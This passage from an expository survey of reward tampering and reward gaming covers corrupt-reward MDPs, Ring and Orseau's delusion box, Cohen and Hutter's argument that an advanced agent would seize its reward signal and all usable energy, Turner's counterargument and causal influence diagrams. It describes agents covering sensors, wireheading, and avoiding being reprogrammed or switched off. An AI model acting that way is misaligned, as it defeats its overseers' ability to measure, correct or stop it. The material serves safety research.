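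Complicated accounting raises similar problems. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and gets its reward from the firm's calculated profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, and the system finds subtle changes to the calculation that raise the profit figure. If the firm tried to sell assets valued at $1 million and got $10 for them, it would discover the problem, but regular sales to check the valuations would be expensive, so the firm may decide not to make them.

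Their other criticism is that a standard MDP uses one reward function both to define success and to train the agent. Whoever sets the task decides what counts as doing it well, while whoever builds the agent decides what data it should learn from, which could be rewards, demonstrations or advice about particular actions. Using one function for both is harmless while feedback is secure, but covering a sensor changes what the robot learns from without changing what the designer wants. With a single reward per step, the model cannot represent that the robot received a 1 and the room was dirty.

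Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a "corrupt feedback MDP" that separates the two. A reward function $r(s, a)$ defines the task and is used only for evaluation. At each step the agent may also send a query, such as "how good would this action be?", and a feedback provider chosen by the agent's builder computes a reply. A corruption function may change the reply before it reaches the agent, depending on the state of the world. In world A, the correct feedback after action 2 is 0, and the corruption function changes it to 1.

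The states in this model have no internal structure, so the modeller has to choose the corruption function by hand. REALab avoids this by storing feedback in the positions of simulated blocks, which an agent can push like any other object.

### Corrupt-reward decision processes

The idea of a corruption function comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their corrupt-reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP, is an MDP with an intended reward $\dot R(s)$ for each state and a corruption function $C$ that determines the observed reward:

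$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one example, water from the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands there. $C_s$ turns every intended reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged everywhere else. Ordinary noise averages out over repeated visits, but this error doesn't because the shower gives a reward of 1 every time.

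The agent receives the state and the observed reward, but never the intended reward. Its only other information is that its environment belongs to some class of CRMDPs. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, which is how much less intended reward it gets than the best policy for its actual environment would. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all environments in the class.

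"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem for classes of environments that allow every possible reward function and every possible corruption function. In such a class, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. To build the mirror, replace the intended reward $\dot R(s)$ with $1 - \dot R(s)$, and replace $C_s(x)$ with $C_s(1 - x)$. The two changes cancel, so the observed rewards stay the same and every policy behaves the same way in both environments. Suppose a policy collects a total intended reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original. It then collects $t - G$ in the mirror. Let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The best possible total in the mirror is $t - m$, so the policy's regret is $M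 - G$ in the original and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in the mirror. Adding these gives

$$(M - G) + (G - m) = M - m$$

At least one of the two regrets is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more. Choosing the original environment with the largest possible gap between $M$ and $m$ completes the proof, because that gap is the worst regret any policy can have.

Rewards for sweeping are genuine in both world A and world B, so B is not the mirror of A. In A's mirror, the designer would want the sweep to fail, so action 1 would have an expected intended reward of 0.2 and action 2 would have 1. If a robot could be in either A or its mirror, the lowest loss it could guarantee would be 0.4 a day, by choosing each action half the time. If it could be in either A or B, it could guarantee a loss of 0.16 a day. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that rewards for sweeping are genuine.

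Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, observed reward has no connection to intended reward. The theorem is useful mainly because it requires designers to state the connection they assume.

### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt and that the designer may know that some states are safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab. They also make the environment easy by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at least half of the states outside the safe set have an intended reward of 1/2 or more.

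A maximiser of observed reward can still do very badly, because it goes wherever the observed reward is highest. More surprisingly, an agent that maximises expected intended reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it can also do very badly. With $n$ states outside the safe set, either agent's worst-case regret per step can approach $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.99 when $n = 100$.

The argument needs only two corrupt states. After exploring, the evidence-using agent settles on the state that looks best given its prior and the rewards it has seen. But the class contains another environment with the same observed rewards, in which that state has the lowest intended reward and some other state has the highest. The agent gets the same data there and makes the same choice. This is a worst-case result, so an agent whose prior suits its environment could do well. But the agent cannot use the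 observed rewards to check whether its prior does, just as it cannot use them to check the probability $w$ in the two-world example.

### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it. If a shower short-circuits the agent's reward sensor, all its evidence about the shower's reward comes through that faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which can give an agent in one state information about the reward of another.

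Their smallest example has two states, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Suppose each state gives feedback about both states, and the feedback from each is 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. These values must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary learner observes only the reward of the state it is in. If it observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, it can rule out only intended rewards of 1 and 0, respectively. The intended rewards could still be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

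More generally, the agent can learn every intended reward in a finite expected time if it can get feedback about each state from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. With more than $2q$ sources, at most $q$ of which are corrupt, a majority vote gives the intended reward. The evidence-using agent's average regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

For the robot in the shower, this could mean asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is a good idea. Information could also come from stories, which can describe a state from almost anywhere, or from careful human evaluations in the lab. Everitt and colleagues are less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goals by watching what they do, because a person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. In one example, an agent always sees the person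 trying to stay in a certain state. Either the person likes it there, or the agent's perception is faulty in that state and the person is trying to leave. The agent sees the same movements at the same frequencies in both cases.

The guarantee requires that corruption depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. That assumption is reasonable for a short-circuited sensor, but less so for a person with a mistaken opinion about showers, who would give the same wrong answer wherever the agent was.

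### Choosing at random among good states

When no such feedback is available, randomness can help. A quantilising agent, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, first explores and then picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state where it is highest.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one of them is corrupt, and the environment is easy in the sense above. With a threshold of about 0.968, at least 32 or so states qualify. The chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and any other choice gives an intended reward of at least 0.968. The expected loss is therefore no more than about 0.06 per step. In general, with $|S|$ states and the best threshold, it is at most

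$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

Randomising helps because corruption can make a state look best, and a maximiser then goes to that state. It would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered by chance. The kind of randomness also matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that occasionally tries a random action will still spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser chooses each state with equal probability.

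Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. One, two or four "goal" tiles had a genuine reward of 0.9, and the other tiles had 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps, with the following average rewards.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, intended | Quantiliser with threshold 0.2, intended | Quantiliser with threshold 0.8, intended |
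|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did much better when there were several goal tiles, although its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, only the goal and the corrupt tile qualify, so even an ideal quantiliser would choose wrongly half the time. The measured result was considerably worse. The grid has too few good tiles for the theorem to apply.

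Later work makes other assumptions about corruption. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, show that an agent can detect corrupt states and learn the best policy if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", which roughly means that the reward changes sharply between corrupt states and their neighbours. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that at each step a biased coin decides whether the learner gets a genuine reward or an arbitrary one chosen by an adversary. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends this to the learner's readings of the next state. The coin is a sensible model of bad data, but the agent has no influence over it. Assuming a small overall chance of corruption is wrong for tampering, because a robot that covers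 its own sensor corrupts the reward whenever it chooses.

### Tampering and gaming

The corruption function in a CRMDP covers any gap between observed and intended reward, whatever its cause. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than by winning, even though it lost every race. The CRMDP treats this like the shower, as a state with a high observed reward and an intended reward of 0. But the game's scoring program worked as written, and the agent didn't interfere with it. The designers had chosen a score that didn't match what they wanted.

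In reward gaming, an agent exploits a badly specified reward function without interfering with the reward process. Kumar and colleagues distinguish this from reward tampering using two assumptions, that feedback is accurate and that it is secure. Gaming occurs when feedback is inaccurate because what the designer specifies doesn't match what the designer wants. If the agent instead corrupts the feedback before it arrives, the feedback is not secure and the agent is tampering.

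The same system could both game its reward and tamper with it. Kumar and colleagues describe an AI economist whose reward combines unemployment, inflation, GDP and other indicators. If the AI sacrifices something important that the reward leaves out, it is gaming the reward. If it changes how surveys count the unemployed, so that the published rate falls while just as many people are out of work, it is tampering.

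The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A longer list of indicators might help with gaming but would not protect the surveys, and independent surveys would not fix a bad list. Africa and Ting similarly argue that gaming requires better reward specifications, whereas tampering requires systems in which agents cannot control their reward signals.

Secure feedback doesn't rule out gaming. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Joar Skalse and others about when an imperfect reward function is "hackable", meaning that some change of policy raises the specified reward but lowers the intended one. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, such as all ways of randomising between actions, the only unhackable reward functions are those that rank policies exactly as the intended one does and trivial ones that rate every policy the same.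 If the agent has only finitely many policies, then under mild conditions there is always a useful, imperfect reward function that is unhackable. Both theorems compare two reward functions, regardless of why they differ.

Some cases are hard to classify. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it looked as if it had grasped the object. They list this as an exploited loophole in the reward function, but one could equally call it tampering with the camera's input, since the gripper blocked the view that the reward depended on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward functions from environments whose bugs let an agent bypass the task, and it too describes the boundary as fuzzy. Whether the gripper was gaming or tampering depends on what the camera was for and how the designer expected it to work, which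 the input-output function doesn't include.

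## What does a reward maximiser do when it can control its inputs?

An agent that maximises observed reward will rewrite its own inputs if it is confident enough that this will work. Ring and Orseau (2011) argued this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* for idealised agents modelled on AIXI. Researchers still disagree about whether systems trained by reinforcement learning would do the same.

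### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designer cares about, such as the room and its dust. Between it and the agent sits a "delusion box", a function that takes each percept from the inner environment and turns it into the percept the agent receives. The agent itself programs this function. Its action at each step is a pair $(d_t, b_t)$, where $b_t$ is an ordinary action and $d_t$ is the program for the box. If the inner environment produces the percept $e'_t$, the agent receives

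$$e_t = d_t(e'_t)$$

At first the box leaves every percept unchanged. A cleaning robot with such a box could still sweep or wait as its ordinary action, and also program the box to pass on the sensor reading but replace the reward with 1.

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign a probability $P$ that a box exists, and they work out how high $P$ can go before the agent must start using the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\bar r$ is the reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists but the agent leaves it alone.

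If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1. If there is no box, it gets at least 0. The value of trying is therefore at least $P$. If the agent doesn't try, it expects $\bar r$ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, so the value of not trying is at most

$$P\bar r + (1 - P) = 1 - P(1 - \bar r)$$

The agent is certain to use the box once $P$ is greater than this, which rearranges to

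$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, when $\bar r = 0.5$, and about 0.83 for a robot that earns 0.8 a day by sweeping.

These figures are upper limits because both bounds assume the worst case for trying the box, in which a failed attempt earns nothing and ordinary work earns the maximum when there is no box. If a failed attempt instead reduces reward by only 0.1, the agent's expected gain from trying the box is $P(1 - \bar r)$ and its expected loss is $0.1(1 - P)$. With $\bar r = 0.5$, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/6. If a failed attempt loses no reward, any positive probability is enough.

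The term "wireheading" goes back to an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) considers the delusion box a precise analogy to that experiment for reward-seeking agents. The analogy is looser for other agents, which have no reward signal to stimulate.

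### Four kinds of agent

Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents that differ only in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to 1. It only needs to change the reward, so it can go on receiving accurate information about everything else.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose $k$ observations in a row would count as success, and reaching the goal in the inner environment takes $l$ steps. Faking the observations is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-k}$ and doing the work is worth at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box once $P > 2^{k-l}$. If three observations are enough and the work takes ten steps, the threshold is 1/128. Although this agent has a goal instead of a reward, its observations still define that goal.

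The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated and causes errors, so the agent programs the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless string of zeros.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. Because the agent wrote the box's output itself, that output may confirm that a box exists, but it cannot help the agent tell one inner environment from another. To learn more, the agent has to let real observations through, so it will not use the box constantly. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

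"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems too quick, because although such an agent does what its definition requires, few designers would want that behaviour for its own sake. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot might study the dust on the floor thoroughly but would have no reason to remove it.

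### When the agent can be destroyed

So far, nothing in the environment could harm the agent. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed still runs the program. For comparison, they define a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

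In one special case, the agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The agent still receives accurate information about the inner environment alongside its altered reward. A reward-seeking agent's best policy is to set the box to 1, which gives it a reward of 1 at every step while its program survives. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0 from then on. Its reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the original program is intact. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so their optimal behaviour is the same.

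The box already gives the cleaning robot the highest possible reward, so the robot's ordinary actions can only affect how long this lasts. It would use them to stay charged, keep away from stairs and avoid anyone who might reprogram it. It would sweep only if that helped keep the reward coming, for example because its owner would otherwise switch it off.

The result depends on what replaces the agent. If the simpleton also set the box to 1, the replacement would not change the reward, and the agent would have no reason to resist it.

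The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents find it harder to survive, because they have to replace real observations with invented ones and so cannot see threats coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before using the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to survive, but survival alone does not give it knowledge.

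A survival agent would not necessarily be good at surviving. Once it thinks an action is likely enough to delete its program for one step, it never tries that action again, so it will not find out if the action has become harmless or even useful.

Ring and Orseau deliberately present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The threshold for using the box follows from simple algebra and holds whenever its bounds do. The survival result is less well supported, because the argument covers only one special case and an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau offer the extension to learning agents as a reasonable assumption.

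### Does reward follow the world or the signal?

The delusion box shows what happens when an agent's objective is observed reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion by starting from an agent that is unsure what its reward depends on.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article for The Decoder, using a hypothetical magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a computer passes the number to an agent as its reward. The number on the box is correct by assumption, which removes the usual worry about a badly chosen measure.

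The agent's past rewards could match either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been equal, so both explanations fit the data. The agent could test them by putting paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It would then receive the number on the paper as its reward, which would rule out the first explanation. After that, the agent would try to maximise the number the camera sees.

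Showing the camera a 1 is easy, but making sure that it records a 1 forever is much harder, because people might intervene or an asteroid might hit the camera. The agent could always use more energy to make such events less likely, even if it were already almost certain of success. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for all the usable energy on Earth.

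### Testing the assumptions

This conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast.

The agent must be at least as good as a person at thinking of possible sources of its reward. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out quickly what might earn points, test its ideas and use what it has learned in the remaining attempts. This requirement seems right for agents that must take on new tasks, but it is doubtful for narrow tasks, where a fixed rule may work well without any ideas about reward.

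The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes gathering information when that is worthwhile. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents, but has designed an agent that violates this assumption. It considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict a low reward for any radically new plan, so the agent avoids such plans.

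A third assumption is that the agent does not initially find the signal explanation far less plausible than the world explanation. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler idea than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and sends me reward when it records a win". But an agent that works in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the signal explanation adds little complexity.

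Designers could try to teach the agent during training that tampered rewards don't count, by holding up the paper themselves a few times and pressing a button that marks those rewards as false. But a slightly longer signal explanation still fits, in which reward matches what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. Cohen thinks repeated moves like this might make the signal explanation so complicated that an agent would ignore it, and would like to see researchers try.

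The argument also assumes that experiments are cheap. How cheap they need to be depends on how long the agent expects to keep acting. Suppose the cleaning robot has $T$ days left and gives probability $w$ to the idea that its reward follows the sensor and not the floor. Sweeping earns 0.8 a day either way. Covering the sensor for a day earns 1 if reward follows the sensor and 0 if it follows the floor, and it settles the question. Testing on the first day is worthwhile if

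$$wT + (1 - w)\,0.8\,(T - 1) > 0.8\,T$$

which simplifies to $w > 4/(T + 4)$. With 5 days left, the robot tests only if $w$ is above 0.44. With 1,000 days left, 0.004 is enough. An initial bias against the signal explanation may therefore stop a short-sighted agent from testing but not a far-sighted one. Cohen accepts that the argument fails for sufficiently "myopic" agents, which care only about their next few rewards.

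The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. One is that some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward. Cohen has proposed a setup that would make this false. The agent and a human operator work in a sealed room, where the agent can only display text and maximises only the rewards it gets before the door opens. It might still mislead the operator, but nothing that happens outside afterwards could raise its reward. However, this setup lets the agent help the world only through what the operator understands and takes away.

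The other assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest that it could win. Cohen argues that we could not count on other AI systems to defend us, because the strongest agent could offer them maximum reward forever to stay out of the way, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument works only if the defenders are themselves far-sighted reward maximisers, since a defender that cared only about the next hour would have little use for reward after that.

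Cohen doubts that weaker agents would cause similar damage on a smaller scale. People would switch off an agent they caught tampering, and an agent that planned ahead would foresee this and behave. This makes the argument hard to test, since it predicts much the same good behaviour from a safe agent as from a dangerous one that is still too weak to stop people from switching it off.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

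Alex Turner makes the best-known objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that training an agent with reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

His argument begins with what reward does during training. REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts a policy directly, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

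$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $R$ is the total reward that followed action $a$ after history $h$. The gradient is the direction in which the action becomes more likely, so a larger reward strengthens the action more. Turner describes this effect by saying that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". $R$ is only a multiplier in the training program, so the policy does not have to represent it or choose actions to increase it.

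Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to each success, and those involve rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training. But if thoughts about the button have never contributed to its successes, training has given it no motive to seize the button.

Turner also disputes two arguments for expecting reward optimizers. One relies on theorems that guarantee certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, provided the agent repeatedly tries every action in every situation. A robot choosing between sweeping and covering its sensor could meet that condition, but a robot in the wider world would destroy itself long before it had tried everything.

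The other argument is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that pursue it. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not generally try to maximise their genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

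He adds that a robot which already cared about tidying would have a reason not to press the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press it more, and a robot that spent its time pressing it would no longer tidy up.

Turner's argument doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, because AIXI is a reward maximiser by definition, but he denies that real training leads towards anything like AIXI. He also rejects a premise that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne need before their six assumptions can apply, namely that the agent chooses its actions for the reward it expects them to bring.

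Turner later limited the essay's scope to model-free methods like REINFORCE. In the version on his own website, TurnTrout, he expects to reach similar conclusions about model-based methods, but suggests that a lot depends on how much of an agent's computation is search when it acts. An agent that searches for the future with the most reward is much closer to AIXI than a robot with well-trained habits is.

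### Replies to Turner

Cohen answers on Hear This Idea that the dispute is partly about words. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes only from winning, while others would say that it wants to win. In his terms, Turner's robot has an enormous bias towards the world explanation, so Turner is rejecting the assumption that the signal explanation starts out reasonably plausible.

His more substantial answer returns to the video games. An agent that faces new tasks can only learn what counts as success in each from something it observes, such as the score. Whatever people call that observation, the agent treats it as evidence about its goal and may be able to interfere with it. This argument is good when applied to agents that keep learning their goals from feedback while they work. It is weaker when applied to a system that gets no reward after training and carries on doing what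 it learned to do.

Cohen points out that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved adaptations to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations, including ones where reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it, and correct the policy before such a situation arose.

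Turner has since given up his 2022 argument that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. In a follow-up essay on TurnTrout in December 2025, Turner wrote that he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, partly for this reason. He also worries that a model might act out the stereotype of the reward-hungry AI, and thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system trained in the standard way would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations and also try to influence the reward signal itself, though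 reward gaming would not count.

Others doubt that training settles whether an agent seeks reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) looks at which motives lead to behaviour that training would strengthen. One is a desire for reward. Another is an unrelated long-term goal, if the agent earns reward to stay in use and pursue that goal later. A mix of narrower motives, each suited to some of the tasks, could earn just as much reward. All of these can produce the same behaviour during training, so high reward does not show which one an agent has.

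The essay does give a reason to expect reward-seeking. If an agent has several separate motives, none of them may fit a new kind of task, whereas a desire for reward applies to every task. Training on varied tasks would then keep strengthening that desire. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that wanting reward is a simple goal that needs no further reasoning about why reward is useful. But it points out that the same is true of similar goals, such as seeking whatever makes developers keep the agent in use, so the agent may not end up seeking reward itself. Developers could expose a plain reward-seeker by openly offering it high reward for bad behaviour. It would accept even if it knew they would then retrain it, while an agent that wanted to stay in use would refuse.

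*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the point about varied tasks into a small mathematical model. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent reasons about reward on a given attempt, $s_r$ its expected reward when it does, and $s_l$ its expected reward when it relies on ordinary skill. Its overall expected reward is

$$p\,s_r + (1 - p)\,s_l$$

Let the agent reason about reward with probability $p = 0.01$, and succeed with probability $s_r = 0.9$ when it does and $s_l = 0.5$ when it doesn't. The model makes each quantity a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of an underlying parameter. Suppose training moves these parameters along the gradient of expected reward, the direction that raises it fastest. The gradient for the parameter behind $p$ is initially $p(1-p)(s_r - s_l)$, or about 0.004. For the parameter behind $s_l$, the agent's ordinary skill, it is $(1-p)\,s_l(1-s_l)$, or about 0.25, which is some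 60 times as large. With a single task, ordinary skill may therefore catch up before the agent has learned to reason about reward, which would remove the advantage of doing so.

Training on many tasks can favour reasoning about reward over ordinary skills. If such reasoning carries over fully from one task to another and ordinary skills do not carry over at all, 100 similar tasks give $p$ a combined push of about 0.4, against 0.25 for each separate skill. In the model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to get the larger push. The model shows how reward-seeking could emerge from training, but it does not estimate how often this happens. "Physics of RL" describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that effects from different tasks add up, and proposes experiments to measure the quantities involved.

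These accounts of selection also omit an AI system's reflection on its own motives, which Turner's argument depends on. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how such reflection might change those motives. Turner's tidying robot leaves the button alone because it works out how pressing it would change its own later behaviour. A robot that never thought that far ahead would lack that reason, and might press the button the first time it had another motive to.

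## What does modelling the reward process reveal?

Modelling the reward process as a set of separate variables shows which parts of it an agent has a reason to influence, and how a designer could change the agent's objective to remove that reason. The usual tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables can affect which and marks the agent's decisions and objective.

### Causal influence diagrams

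Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict how systems trained to optimise an objective will behave. This requires the arrows to represent causal relationships, a condition that *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) includes in the definition.

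A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its objective, and circles are everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that one variable can affect another, while an arrow into a square means that the agent knows a variable's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. A full model also specifies the probability of each circle's and diamond's value given the variables that point to it. The agent supplies the probabilities for the squares by choosing a policy, and it chooses the one that maximises the expected sum of the diamonds.

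Consider again the cleaning robot that can sweep, which cleans the room with probability 0.8, or take another action that always gives a reward of 1. In world A that action covers the dust sensor, and in world B it runs a better vacuum. A black-box model relates actions to rewards in the same way in both worlds. A causal influence diagram of world A has two paths from the action to the reward:

$$\text{action} \to \text{floor} \to \text{sensor reading} \to \text{reward}$$

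$$\text{action} \to \text{sensor cover} \to \text{sensor reading} \to \text{reward}$$

World B has only the path through the floor, so the two worlds now have different models.

*Agent Incentives* uses a thought experiment to define when an agent has an incentive to control a variable $X$. Start from an optimal policy $\pi^*$. Then let $X$ alone respond as if the agent had taken some other action $d$, while everything else still responds to the action the agent really took. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if, for every optimal policy, this can change the expected value of the objective $U$:

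$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

In world A, the optimal policy is to cover the sensor, which earns 1. If the cover alone responded as if the robot had swept, the sensor would be uncovered, the floor would still be dirty, and the reward would be 0. The robot therefore has an incentive to control the cover. If the floor alone responded as if the robot had swept, it would probably be clean, but the reward would still be 1 because the covered sensor reads "clean" either way. The robot therefore has no incentive to control the floor.

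One can often rule out an incentive without knowing any probabilities. Influencing a variable $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision to the objective. Otherwise, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the objective. *Agent Incentives* proves this for a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy.

A variable can lie on a path to the reward without giving the robot an incentive to control it, as the floor does in world A. An arrow means only that one variable *can* affect another, so we can use a diagram to rule out an instrumental goal but not to prove that one is present. A missing path also doesn't rule out side effects. For example, the robot's motor may keep the neighbours awake even though their sleep is not on any path to its reward.

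If every path from a variable to the objective passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot might wipe the lens of the camera it uses to steer.

Diagrams can also help designers find repairs. If a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, its diagram has a path from posts through the user's opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make those opinions easier to exploit. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding it for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The diagram then has no path from the user's later opinions to the objective. This works only if the predictor leaves out the effect of earlier posts. Designers could arrange that by training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the system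 offered it alone.

### Adding the reward process

A standard MDP has no variable for a reward program or a sensor, so the same transitions can describe either tampering or a board game with bonus squares. Everitt and colleagues add variables for both in the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering.

The model of reward-function tampering also includes the implemented reward function at each step, $\Theta^R_t$, and the intended one, $\Theta^R_*$. In state $S_t$, the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$. The agent's actions or the user's corrections can change the implemented function from step to step. The designer lists the conditions under which the implemented function should match the intended one, at least eventually. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of these conditions fail.

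The model of input tampering includes a variable $\Theta^O_t$ that describes how the observation depends on the state, so that $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$. Some variation in $\Theta^O_t$ is harmless, such as the change in a robot's view when it turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range the designer intended.

Their running example is a gridworld where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the observed reward:

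$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. The agent can flip each setting by stepping on its tile. Stepping on the user's tile corrects both settings, and the shortest way to the rocks and diamonds crosses that tile. The designer requires that the agent not walk around the user or step on the settings.

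Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent would do here under different objectives. The table's last column assumes that there are one diamond and two rocks, and that the agent can get every object its objective favours into the goal area.

| Objective | Behaviour | Final intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward (standard agent) | Makes both settings +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds | −1 |
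| Current reward function, planning around later changes | Avoids the user and the settings, and gathers rocks | −2 |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Crosses the user's tile, leaves the settings alone and gathers diamonds | 1 |
| Intended reward function, learned directly | Visits the user as soon as possible and gathers diamonds | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds | 1 |

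The standard agent ends up with an observed reward of 3 per step. Its actions can raise later rewards by moving objects ($A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$), which benefits the user, or by changing the settings ($A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$), which does not.

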